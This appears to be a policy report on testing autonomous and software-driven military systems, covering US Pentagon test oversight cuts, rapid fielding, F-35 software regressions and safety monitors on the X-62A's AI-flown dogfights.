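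Live flights can check the simulation's predictions of common events fairly quickly. If it predicts that a drone will reach its target in 90% of flights and the drone succeeds in only 12 of 20, the simulation is almost certainly wrong. Predictions of rare events are much harder to check. Suppose the simulation predicts one wrongful attack in 400 encounters, but the true rate is one in 100. A test of 20 live encounters would still have about an 80% chance of including no wrongful attack, so it would probably not reveal the error.

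For rare mistakes, testers have to trust the simulation partly because it gets common events right. That trust is more reasonable if they have also checked the steps that lead to the mistake. For instance, they could photograph real buses from the air and compare how often the recogniser misidentifies the real and the simulated ones. An error in 30% or 40% of frames is common enough to measure without waiting for a drone to attack.

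Engineers also revise the simulator, which can change test results. A team that updates the drone's software and the simulator in the same week won't know which update caused a difference unless it also runs the old software in the new simulator.

### AI-written code and prototypes

The 2026 instruction also covers code that AI tools write. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a security-critical or safety-critical function. Developers remain fully accountable for AI-generated code. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, took this as a hint that personnel could face consequences if something goes wrong. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software.

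The glossary doesn't define "safety-critical function", so if an AI tool had proposed the library update, an engineer could reasonably have classed it as routine maintenance. A reviewer who did look at it might have seen only a new version number. Human reviewers are much better at catching errors visible in the code than errors that appear only when the drone processes an image of a bus.

Reviewers' time may also limit how fast a team can work. If an AI tool proposes 40 changes a day to a weapon's targeting code and a careful review takes half an hour, the team needs 20 hours of review a day. It could hire more reviewers or accept fewer changes, but the easiest choice is to review less carefully, and the approval record would look the same if it did.

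The instruction exempts research and prototype software from all its requirements, based on the budget category that pays for it, until the software "transitions into acquisition or operational use". Laboratories therefore do not have to prepare evidence packages for experiments they may abandon within a week. But a promising drone can move quickly from the workshop to a combat unit, and the instruction would then apply to software whose developers may never have kept records of how they built or tested earlier versions. The instruction also does not define "operational use", so a trial by soldiers close to the front might or might not count.

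### Faster approval for counter-drone systems

On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to set up a single, department-wide process for authorizing counter-drone systems. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that the aim was to cut the time for an authorization to operate from months to days or weeks. The officials had 30 days to set up the process, according to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026). Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of the memo, but the changes Vincent (2026) described in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* concern legal support and reviews, not authorizations.

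The faster process is for systems that have already been tested and validated, so formally it shortens only the cybersecurity approval. Shortening it is sensible, since a base that waits months for approval goes without the system's protection. But the order also makes the tests a larger share of the wait, so officials looking to save more time would naturally turn to them next. If authorization takes 13 weeks and behavioural tests take two, the tests account for 13% of the wait. If authorization takes one week, the same tests account for two-thirds of it.

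The memo also bars the services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". Someone would have to judge whether the drone's new picture library creates such a risk before anyone had tested the updated drone on buses.

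## Rapid fielding and the smaller role of operational testing

Independent operational testers are supposed to step in when data from a software pipeline can't show how a weapon will behave against an enemy. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees this testing, lost most of its civilian posts in 2025. The armed services are also using a fast buying route more often, and the law doesn't place that route under DOT&E's oversight. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth defends these changes by arguing that slow procurement endangers troops more than lighter testing does.

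### The fast routes

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the US government for Congress. According to its report *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), 79 major weapon programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, up from ten years in 2019.

For these major programmes, the law requires operational testing before full production. DOT&E must approve the test plans and report the results if research and development will cost more than $525 million, in 2020 dollars, or procurement more than $3 billion (Albon, 2025, *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*). The manufacturer may not take part in the tests. According to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), the Pentagon can often build only about 10% of the planned total until Congress has DOT&E's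 report. The report is only advisory, so the secretary of defense can order full production of a weapon with serious faults.

Since 2020 the services have been able to choose quicker acquisition routes. The middle tier of acquisition, which they use for prototypes and rapid production, skips many of the traditional steps. Military Times (2026) reports that it falls outside DOT&E's formal mandate. The office can still add a middle-tier programme to its oversight list and review the programme's testing. If it doesn't, the service that wants the weapon also judges whether it has passed its tests.

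Urgent capability acquisition supplies equipment that troops need quickly, often for a current conflict. Many such purchases are too small to trigger the legal requirement. A $50 million order for jammers, for example, is far below both thresholds, so DOT&E would oversee it only by choice.

The software pathway is for programs that developers release in short cycles. Under the Pentagon's software testing manual, operational testing on this pathway becomes a series of small tests instead of one large test at the end, and data from the development pipeline can replace some of the small tests.

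GAO compared the Pentagon's testing policies with the methods of companies that develop complex products quickly. These companies do so partly by involving testers early, testing repeatedly and regularly asking users what they think. The Pentagon's policies for urgent purchases and software included some of these practices, but those for major programmes and for the middle tier, despite its fast schedule, mostly didn't.

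A service can also issue a weapon before its operational testing is complete. The Army has begun issuing limited numbers of its new XM7 rifle to units under rapid-fielding authorities while it reviews wider adoption, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*. An autonomous drone issued this way could go through several software versions while soldiers were using it, before its initial operational test and therefore before Directive 3000.09's specific retesting duty applied.

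### The 2025 cuts

Hegseth ordered the cuts on 27 May 2025. His memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), limited DOT&E to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. It put the office's senior executives on leave and ended contractor support within seven days, though the office could ask for some contractors back after 60 days. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant work that the law didn't require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He also wrote that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

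Kirby's *Test subject* reports that Congress had given the office about $350 million for that year. The office had 126 authorized civilian posts, so the memo abolished 96. Even at $250,000 each, cutting those posts would save only $24 million. Most of the remaining saving would have to come from contracts and other spending, including money for the analysts who helped the office interpret test results.

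According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 106 of the 126 posts were filled at the time. By January 2026 the office had recovered to 45 authorized posts, but unevenly. The table gives the number of civilian posts in five of the office's areas, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
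|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The air and land teams, which would presumably oversee most attack drones, have recovered least. The office also closed a directorate that covered emerging technologies, and its remaining staff told GAO that they lacked expertise in electronic warfare, according to Military Times. That expertise matters for autonomous weapons because someone has to judge whether an earlier jamming test still applies after the enemy changes its jammers.

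The oversight list shrank too, from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. Some of the programmes that left the list had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. The drop of 92 therefore overstates the loss of scrutiny. The workload still grew, from about two programmes per authorized civilian post before the cuts to nearly four in January 2026.

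The Pentagon told Senator Elizabeth Warren on 5 August 2025 that the shorter list contained 251 programmes. Two days later, according to her office, DOT&E published a version dated 31 July that left out 94 of them.

### The 2026 review

From January to June 2026, GAO examined the reorganisation. Its auditors compared staffing records from before and after the memo and interviewed officials at DOT&E and elsewhere in the Pentagon. They also reviewed documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses, the non-profit research centre that stores much of the office's test data, but did not test any weapons.

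GAO concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Action officers, the staff who follow individual programmes, said they had more programmes to cover and sometimes lacked the right expertise. They thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults.

Staff also had trouble accessing test data for about two months when the contract with the institute stopped. Such an interruption is especially harmful when software changes often, because testers need the old version's results to find out whether an update has made a weapon worse.

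In February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. Action officers worried that the services could use the middle-tier route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. Military Times attributes the gap in oversight to the reorganisation, but a count from one month can't show how much of the gap existed before the reorganisation.

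Even if DOT&E had picked those 15 at random and found no serious fault in any of them, as many as 18 of the other 95 could still have one, at the usual 95% confidence level. In practice the office probably picks the programmes that worry it most, which is a better use of its time but makes the results harder to apply to the others.

Military Times points out that GAO identified a risk but didn't confirm that any faulty weapon had reached troops unnoticed. The action officers also had a personal stake, since many of their colleagues had lost their jobs. Still, a smaller office will document fewer faults whether or not weapons get worse, so a lack of reported faults would be weak evidence that the cuts did no harm.

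GAO made no formal recommendations, but it asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly put middle-tier programmes under DOT&E's oversight. It also raised the possibility of a government-run store of test data, so that testers wouldn't lose access to the data in another contract dispute.

Some Republicans also had doubts about the cuts. Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee on defence spending, called the decision "surprising", according to Bloomberg News (2026). Congress ordered Hegseth to report, within two months of the spending law, on how the Pentagon would still meet the requirements for independent testing. The Pentagon had not delivered the report by May 2026.

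### The counter-drone memo

The autumn 2026 memo on counter-drone systems changes officials' incentives as well as their deadlines. Vincent reports that Hegseth told them to record any delay or denial of a request to use such a system as a "risk of inaction" and to send the record to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's defences against drones. If the responsible official hasn't acted within 30 days, the requesting unit notifies Hegseth's office.

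The memo responds to repeated flights by unidentified drones over American bases, some reportedly in coordinated swarms. In January 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general published a warning titled *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026). An official in Washington who delays a jammer that a base has requested doesn't suffer the consequences if a drone hits that base. Writing down the harm that waiting could cause makes the official consider it.

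But an official who refuses a request must also write a rationale and expect the task force to read it, so approval is easier. The refusal may be right, for instance if nobody has checked whether the jammer disrupts a nearby hospital's radios. Officials would weigh the dangers of delay and early approval more evenly if they also had to record the risk of approving a system too soon. The memo does say that it doesn't authorise anyone to compromise safety, and its requirement for tested systems is a further safeguard.

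The memo also tells officials to use interim or time-limited approvals when tests support a finding of low or manageable risk, according to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace*. Such approvals suit weapons whose test results expire, but a calendar date is a crude limit. In the expiry model from the start of this report, if the enemy makes a relevant change every four weeks on average, the tested pairing has only about a one-in-three chance of lasting through a 30-day approval, even if the jammer's own software doesn't change. An approval that also lapsed when either side's software changed would better match how long the test results stay valid.

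Officials must also reuse earlier approvals and test data for comparable decisions. Vincent reports that the task force will keep a shared collection of technical data and hazard assessments for this purpose. Reuse can avoid much repeated work when two bases buy the same equipment. It is riskier for judging how systems interact, because a jammer that worked safely at one base may disable friendly drones at another.

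The inspector general seems to have become more interested in such interactions. In April 2026 the office announced a review of how the services were following the task force's guidance on testing, buying and using counter-drone systems. In June it renamed the review *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026).

### The case for fielding faster

Hegseth summed up the policy in a speech in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A programme might waste money on a weapon that needs fixing later, but troops would have something to fight with in the meantime. This trade-off is reasonable for a jammer that might work less well than promised, but less convincing for a weapon that selects its own targets, because a fault in its software is itself an operational risk.

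Support for reform extends beyond the Trump administration. Heidi Shyu, the under secretary for research and engineering under President Biden, told Kirby that she had argued for streamlining the layers of testing because adversaries would field their systems far faster. She wanted DOT&E to help programmes with their work as well as evaluate it. Rapid software updates strengthen her point, since an evaluation that takes six months may describe a version that troops no longer use.

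The sequence of manufacturer's, developmental and operational tests also duplicates work. DOT&E itself now wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the divisions between these phases. It plans to use data from every stage, from the manufacturer's first trials to early use by troops. A drone flight against a realistic jammer could count towards both the engineers' test and the users' test if both tests were of the same software version.

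Defenders can also point out that the services have their own operational test organisations, which run the trials, while DOT&E approves the plans and evaluates the results. Cutting DOT&E removes a layer of review without cancelling the trials themselves. Hegseth told the Senate in June 2025 that the services, the regional commands and the Joint Staff had all identified redundant decision-making as a cause of years of delay.

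The strongest argument for rapid fielding is that soldiers die when weapons arrive late. Suppose a new jammer would save two soldiers a week and an independent test would delay it by six weeks, so that 12 soldiers die during the delay. If one jammer design in five has a serious fault that the test would catch, that fault would have to kill more than 60 people for the test to save more lives than the delay loses. These numbers are invented, but they show why a commander under attack might reasonably refuse to wait.

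If a unit could use the jammer under restrictions while testers work, the test would lead to far fewer than 12 deaths. The calculation also changes for an autonomous weapon, because one software fault can cause many deaths before anybody traces it.

It is also unclear how much delay testing causes. Programmes often blame delays on problems found in tests, but GAO calls testing the "canary in the coal mine". In its experience, programmes begin with unrealistic plans, and tests reveal existing problems. If a drone can't tell a bus from a missile launcher, cancelling the test won't make it ready any sooner.

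### The case for an independent office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 because it didn't trust the services to judge their own weapons. Douglas Schmidt, who directed the office from April 2024 to January 2025, told Kirby, "You don't want the students to grade their own papers." Service testers work for the same service that has promised Congress a new weapon by a certain date. The pressure to meet that date could lead even honest testers to choose the older decoy for a trial, or to leave buses out of a target recogniser's test because nobody asked for them.

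Independence also depends on rank. DOT&E's senior deputies had roughly the standing of a two-star general when dealing with the services. After the reorganisation, lower-ranking action officers took on the deputies' roles alongside their own work. According to Senator Warren's office (2026), GAO's auditors reported that the senior posts were part of why the services saw DOT&E as relevant. An action officer who wants another month of trials may now have to argue with a general's staff.

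Unnamed sources told Albon that DOT&E's decision to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's $175 billion missile defence project, finally provoked the cuts. Hegseth denied that the concerns were specific to Golden Dome. If the sources are right, the office lost staff partly for doing its job, and other overseers will have noticed. But the sources also described long-standing friction between the office and the services, so the cuts might have happened anyway.

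Automation is meant to make up for some of the missing people. Amy Henninger, Trump's nominee to lead the office, told senators in July 2025 that she would push for speed, automation and digital testing wherever possible. Schmidt thinks making simulations realistic enough would probably cost more than the staff they were supposed to replace. His objection is particularly strong for weapons that interact with an enemy, because somebody has to keep the simulated enemy up to date.

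The public has also lost easy access to the office's findings. POGO, which has posted copies, reports that DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports on 30 July 2026. According to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official said that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to assemble a detailed picture of American weaknesses. That is a poor reason to hide old reports, which any interested government has had years to download, though it is a fair worry about future ones.

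### Fast fielding in practice

Critics' best-known example is the M16 rifle, which the military gave to troops in Vietnam without adequate testing. It jammed in combat, and POGO quotes a Marine who said that as many as half the rifles failed in some fights. The case shows how dangerous a missed fault can be, but not how many such faults DOT&E has prevented since, because nobody knows which weapons would have failed without the office.

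Its successor, the XM7, offers a more recent example of what independent testers contribute. DOT&E reported that the rifle, with its computerised sight, had a low probability of completing one 72-hour wartime mission without a critical failure. In 2025 the office then stopped overseeing the rifle's operational testing and kept oversight only of its live-fire testing. Live-fire tests examine how well the rifle kills, so a sight that stops working on the second day could easily go unnoticed. The Army may fix the problem without DOT&E, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether it has.

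The war in Ukraine provides the strongest argument for rapid fielding. Drones that Ukrainian officials approved within days have become central to the country's defence. The Russian firmware release with the disabled motor stop shows both the benefit and the drawback of speed. Neither example provides much evidence about weapons that choose their own targets, since a person still selected the target for nearly all of these drones.

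American evidence for speed is thinner. Joint Interagency Task Force 401's *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months* (2026) says that the task force's first six months demonstrated "that speed and accountability can coexist". Quick deliveries are evidence of speed, but judging accountability would require knowing what happened when a system failed.

GAO's study of private companies is more useful, because those companies became fast by testing earlier and more often. Copying them would require testers who join a programme at the start and stay through every release, and DOT&E now has fewer people to do that. Even its old staff could not have examined every release, since just ten autonomous weapons with software updates every two weeks would produce 260 a year. An office of any plausible size would have to leave most of those to the services' testers and choose a few to examine itself,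 such as a retrained target recogniser or a new rule for sharing out targets. Choosing well requires people who understand both the software and the enemy's electronic warfare, and the remaining staff reported a gap in electronic warfare.

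## Frequent software releases on the F-35

Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 fighter for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps and for allied countries. The aircraft runs on more than 8 million lines of code, according to Bloomberg's *Lockheed’s F-35s Get a Flawed $14 Billion Software Upgrade*. In 2018 the programme began trying to release new software every six months, and DOT&E has reported on the aircraft almost every year since. Updates repeatedly broke working functions, and squadrons found faults that testers had missed. The programme later slowed its releases, but the problems continued, so speed can't be the only cause.

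### The six-month plan

The F-35's original development phase ended in April 2018 with 941 open deficiencies, the Pentagon's term for documented faults. Of these, 102 were in Category 1, the most serious. Under a new process called Continuous Capability Development and Delivery, engineers would correct old faults and add new functions in the same releases. Winter (2019), who then ran the programme, told Congress that the process would provide timely, affordable upgrades in increments.

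Software on other fighters had changed much more slowly. FlightGlobal quotes DOT&E as saying that new increments had taken two years on the F/A-18 and three on the F-22. In its report for fiscal year 2018, DOT&E already called the F-35's schedule "high risk" because the programme planned to put so much into each six-month release.

The programme expected Lockheed's laboratories and simulators to replace some flight testing. Developmental and operational testers would then fly each new version together and recommend, within seven days of the last flight, whether to produce it. DOT&E pointed out that neither group could fully analyse its data that quickly. The matching mission data usually arrived even later.

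Operational testers began with small, controlled flights on early versions of the software. They also joined large military exercises to see how the F-35 worked with other aircraft. The most informative tests were full missions against varied numbers of enemy aircraft and missile systems, generally with the final software. These missions came last, so any delay reduced the time for them. O'Toole (2021) told Congress that the first version of each release had often been deficient and that repeated corrections left less time for operational testing.

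### Working functions that stopped working

By late 2019 the programme had tried to field three versions of the new software, but had left out some planned functions and damaged others that used to work. The F-35's sensors, weapons, software and mission data are closely integrated, so a change to one can disturb the rest.

Engineers planned four builds, or test versions, of software version 30R04 but needed 12. After six months and four builds, the programme sent the software to combat units, which found multiple faults. Engineers prepared a replacement to correct 19 deficiencies and 37 other recorded anomalies. It reached squadrons in July 2020, four months late, and operational testers then found eight more deficiencies, two of them in Category 1, according to DOT&E.

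A new build of 30R04 arrived about every five weeks on average. If a full set of repeat flights had taken eight weeks, the results would have been out of date even if the enemy had changed nothing, because engineers would already have replaced the build being tested.

The table gives DOT&E's figures for five successive versions.

| Version | Builds planned | Builds needed | First developmental flight to release |
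|---|---|---|---|
| 30R04 | 4 | 12 | About 13 months |
| 30R05 | 4 | At least 7 | Never released |
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | 13 months |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | 13 months |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | More than 45 months |

The programme released 30R07 on its planned date, but without all the planned functions.

In 2021, engineers adding functions for one weapon to the F-35's software broke functions of another, the AIM-120 air-to-air missile, that had worked in an earlier version. The Pentagon left this out of the public edition of DOT&E's report, but POGO obtained the fuller edition, according to Defense News' *Full weapons tester report highlights F-35 availability, software problems* (2022). The public edition, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for the 2021 fiscal year, gives a likely reason for such faults, which is that the programme hadn't given its developmental testers enough money for comprehensive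 regression testing. Congress had already required briefings on the subject in its defence act for that year.

Regressions continued in the 30R08 software. During the 2025 fiscal year, operational testers wrote 17 deficiency reports about it, six of them in Category 1. Many of the 17 concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*.

The programme office had a reasonable defence on some points. Open Category 1 deficiencies fell from 102 in April 2018 to five in March 2022, although the totals don't show how many the programme corrected and how many it downgraded. The office also closed 171 deficiency reports of all kinds in 2021. But the number of open reports fell only from 871 to 845 over roughly the same period, so about 145 new ones must have been added. A spokesperson said most new reports concerned newly added functions. Those faults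 are less worrying than regressions because squadrons don't yet rely on those functions.

Early releases also brought useful improvements. One added a system the services had prioritised, which automatically prevents the aircraft from flying into the ground. The programme released it for the F-35A and F-35B but held it back from the F-35C, the aircraft carrier version, because testing on that variant wasn't complete.

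### Technology Refresh 3

The programme was also replacing the aircraft's main computers, memory and cockpit displays. This upgrade, Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), costs $1.9 billion, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), and many later functions depend on it. Engineers designed its first software, 40R01, to do on the new computers what 30R07 did on the old ones. That should have made regressions easier to recognise, because testers could compare the two versions function by function.

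Developmental flights began in January 2023. By the end of September, testers had completed 32 of 205 planned flights. In that year's report, DOT&E attributed the slow progress to aircraft modifications, immature software, unstable electronics and time spent finding faults.

Lockheed had planned to deliver the first TR-3 aircraft in July 2023. The software didn't work properly on the new hardware, so the services refused the jets and Lockheed stored them. A year later, the services agreed to take them with a reduced version of the software. According to DOT&E's 2024 report, engineers had made this version more stable by disabling some combat functions that older F-35s already had, and pilots could use the jets for training.

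Both money and test results influenced this decision. According to Forecast International's *A Sobering Report on the DoD's Largest Weapons Program* (2025), GAO found that officials partly wanted to avoid leaving more than 100 aircraft, worth about $9 billion, parked at the factory. The Pentagon still withheld $5 million per jet until the new aircraft could fly in combat, as Losey (2024) reported in *US has accepted 36 upgraded F-35s since lifting delivery pause*. Disabling unreliable functions and restricting the aircraft to training sensibly limited the danger but left squadrons with new jets that couldn't fight.

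By the end of September 2025, Lockheed had delivered 158 TR-3 aircraft, but the US services had received none that were ready for combat. The programme considered both 40R01 and its successor, 40R02, unsuitable for operational testing and now planned to begin that testing with 40R03. GAO reported that all 110 F-35s delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days, mainly because of TR-3. The wider modernisation programme, Block 4, was more than $6 billion over its original estimate and at least five years late. The Pentagon expects to finish a reduced version in 2031.

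The TR-3 jets still couldn't fly in combat in June 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*. F-35s could perform all their assigned missions only 25% of the time in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 38% in 2021. Air Force officials blamed part of the 2025 drop on scarce parts, corrosion and new jets with delayed software, according to Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026).

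A Navy depot has begun converting older F-35Bs to TR-3 (Satam, 2026, *FRCE Delivers First F-35Bs with Technology Refresh-3 Upgrades*). If these jets get the same restricted software, they will lose combat functions they had before the upgrade. In October 2026 the Pentagon agreed to a ten-year framework for buying at least 850 more F-35s, which needs approval and money from Congress (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon, Lockheed agree to 10-year deal for 850 F-35 jets*).

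### How much of this came from speed

The rapid pace of releases probably explains why so many faults reached squadrons around 2020, but it doesn't explain the later delays well. The programme moved to yearly releases with 30R08, which first flew in December 2021, and that version fared worse than earlier ones. In February 2024, operational testers stopped testing it because of two Category 1 deficiencies and poor stability.

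The two schedules are hard to compare because a yearly release may contain more changes than a six-monthly one, and TR-3 was diverting money and test aircraft from the older software. But the slower schedule clearly wasn't enough to solve the problem.

The six-month schedule led directly to the seven-day deadline for recommendations and the early release of 30R04. Releases were also so frequent that cybersecurity testers couldn't examine every update thoroughly. DOT&E (2024) concluded that trying to meet the schedule had delayed new functions compared with the original plans.

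The F-35 programme tried to deliver software in large increments every six months. The size of these releases made matters worse, because faults are harder to trace in a large change.

Regression testing was poor mainly because of a shortage of money and equipment, though frequent releases increase the cost. Suppose a full set of regression tests takes 100 flights. A programme that makes two releases a year needs 200 flights a year if it tests only the final versions, but 1,200 if each release takes six builds and testers repeat the full set for every build. Automated software tests can replace many of these flights, but some weapons tests still require an aircraft to release a weapon. Testers planned 14 such tests of a new guided bomb on the F-35B with software version 30R07. They completed one and postponed the rest, while the Marine Corps flew with that software.

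The programme had counted on laboratories to reduce the need for flights. But Lockheed's laboratories couldn't reproduce realistic flight conditions or enough targets, and DOT&E wrote in 2020 that the programme had done very little to upgrade them. In 2022, DOT&E was still calling for more laboratories that run the aircraft's actual hardware and software.

The most important simulator, the Joint Simulation Environment, puts pilots in cockpits against large numbers of modern air defences that test ranges can't provide. The programme planned to have it ready in 2017, but testers completed the required 64 trials only in September 2023. Those trials provided the best evidence of how the F-35 and modern air defences respond to each other, but they used a model of 30R02, an early version of the software, although the services had been receiving 30R07 since May 2022. The results helped officials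 decide to approve full production in March 2024. The programme expects to have the simulator approved for operational tests of 30R08 in the 2027 fiscal year, about five years after that version first flew.

GAO recommends wider use of digital models to deliver new functions faster. In 2020, DOT&E warned other programmes to learn from the F-35, which had planned to rely on such models without funding them. A programme can follow both recommendations if it builds and checks its models before it reduces flight testing.

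The late TR-3 hardware was a single large change that had little to do with frequent software releases, but it affected the older aircraft too. The programme stopped some software work to pay for TR-3 and converted most of its developmental test aircraft to the new hardware. Operational testers then had to use their own aircraft to help engineers find faults in the older software.

### What carries over to cheap drones

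A small attack drone has far less code than an F-35 and fewer functions that can interfere with each other, so its regressions should be rarer and easier to find. But the Russian developers who disabled their drones' motor stop made the same sort of mistake as the engineers who broke the AIM-120 functions. The F-35's record is a good reason to expect such faults in drones, though it can't be used to predict how often they will occur.

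Drones are also much easier to test-fly than F-35s. F-35 testers averaged less than one TR-3 flight a week in 2023, and they must plan for 12 operational test aircraft to have eight available for most missions. A drone workshop could make 32 flights in a day or two and afford to crash several drones. The time and expense of test flights are therefore a weak excuse for a drone maker to skip regression tests.

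Testing against a realistic opponent is harder. F-35 testers have radar emulators, instrumented ranges and an expensive simulator, and even these have been inadequate. A drone workshop may have only one borrowed jammer. It also has no equivalent of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, to count its drones' deficiencies every year.

TR-3 engineers were trying to reproduce existing functions on new computers, and they ended up disabling some of those functions to keep the aircraft stable. Drone makers could face a similar problem, because a workshop that runs out of one flight controller may load the same software onto another and assume that the drone will behave as before. A drone therefore needs the full set of regression tests after a change of chip, even if nobody has deliberately changed how it behaves.

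Unstable software is more dangerous without a pilot. When an F-35's mission systems malfunction in flight, the pilot can restart them. DOT&E says that pilots often don't report these restarts and that the maintenance system doesn't record them automatically, so nobody knows exactly how unstable the software is. If a drone's target recogniser freezes after the radio link fails, nobody can restart it. Engineers can make it restart automatically, but then they need to test what the drone does while the recogniser is off, and whether it goes back to searching or continues towards the last object it was tracking.

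## Retesting an AI pilot between flights: the X-62A

Engineers have updated the software that flies the X-62A and sent the aircraft up again within hours. By comparison, a new version of the F-35's software often took about 13 months to get from its first developmental flight to release. The X-62A is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 at the Air Force Test Pilot School in California, and machine-learning programs have flown it in mock air combat since December 2022. The team can work this quickly because an older, separate safety system takes control from the AI before the AI endangers the aircraft, but that system doesn't test whether a new version fights better than the last one.

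### The flights of 2022 and 2023

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019 and chose dogfighting, or air combat within visual range, as its test problem. In a simulator contest in August 2020, the winning AI agent (a program that chooses its own actions) beat an experienced F-16 pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first real flights, in December 2022. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory each flew its own algorithms on the X-62A. A safety pilot was on board, and the opponents and weapons were simulated.

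An Air Force programme for longer-range combat shared the X-62A. The two programmes flew 12 tests in 16 days, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, and engineers could switch from one programme's algorithm to the other's in minutes.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from colliding. The results of the fights are classified.

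Kohler also reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, or almost 5,000 lines per flight. DefenseScoop (2024) dates the 21 flights from December 2022 to September 2023, whereas Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* puts them all before the dogfights. The number of lines changed is a poor guide to how much the AI's behaviour changed, because retraining may not change the code at all, and tidying up a program can alter thousands of lines without affecting what it does.

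### From the simulator to the next flight

The ACE agents learned to dogfight through reinforcement learning. They tried manoeuvres in billions of simulated fights and received a numerical reward for the ones that worked. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes training that runs around the clock, with the best agents facing increasingly capable opponents. An agent moved on to live flight only once it was routinely safe in simulation.

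The agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but those simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe. The developers added structural limits before the live flights, so the earlier victories were weaker evidence about the new agents. Without those limits, an agent could gain an advantage by turning more tightly than any real aircraft could.

Between simulation and flight, engineers can run the new agent on the aircraft's actual computer, which is called hardware-in-the-loop testing. This can reveal timing faults that a pure simulation hides. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes such a fault in a learned controller for an interceptor drone. The controller had trained on data that arrived 40 to 50 times a second, but in early flight tests the data arrived only 10 to 20 times a second. A bench test with the real data link could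 have exposed the mismatch before take-off.

The interceptor's developers also couldn't tell at first whether failures in the air came from the controller or from the system that located the target. To separate the two, they replaced the real target with a virtual one, and the controller could then intercept it. But in training, each engagement had stopped at the moment of interception, and a simulation that ends there can't show what a weapon does after a miss. In the air, the drone flew through the virtual target and, in three of six engagements, turned aggressively to find it again.

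ACE's first flights also differed somewhat from the simulations, though DARPA reported no major problems. Engineers loaded revised agents from laptops beside the aircraft, and sometimes loaded them after take-off. The team on the longer-range programme could fly an agent, update it using the flight data and fly the new version within hours. An official on that programme credited this speed to the X-62A's "safety trips".

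These safety trips monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the AI, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Engineers proved this system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft in 2022. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that every AI flight had counted as "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than flying an F-16 normally.

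According to Kohler, the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but the trips can also disconnect an agent automatically, and Kohler doesn't give a count of those disconnections. A count would help testers compare two versions of an agent, since more disconnections would suggest that the new version flies closer to the limits.

### Run-time assurance, step by step

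The safety trips are a form of run-time assurance, in which a simple, well-tested program supervises a complicated one during flight and overrides it when it is about to break a limit. The trips do this abruptly, by disconnecting the AI. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler protective layer called Guardrails, which they flew on the X-62A in September 2024. Throughout the flight, it repeats four steps:

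1. It reads the aircraft's position and motion, along with the commands from the pilot, who may be a human or an AI.
2. It predicts what would happen if the aircraft immediately began a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level 180-degree turn.
3. It finds the point in that predicted turn where the aircraft would come closest to breaking a limit, and checks that the aircraft could complete the turn. The smallest gap it finds is the safety margin, h.
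4. It blends the pilot's commands with those of the backup manoeuvre, which gets more weight as the margin shrinks.

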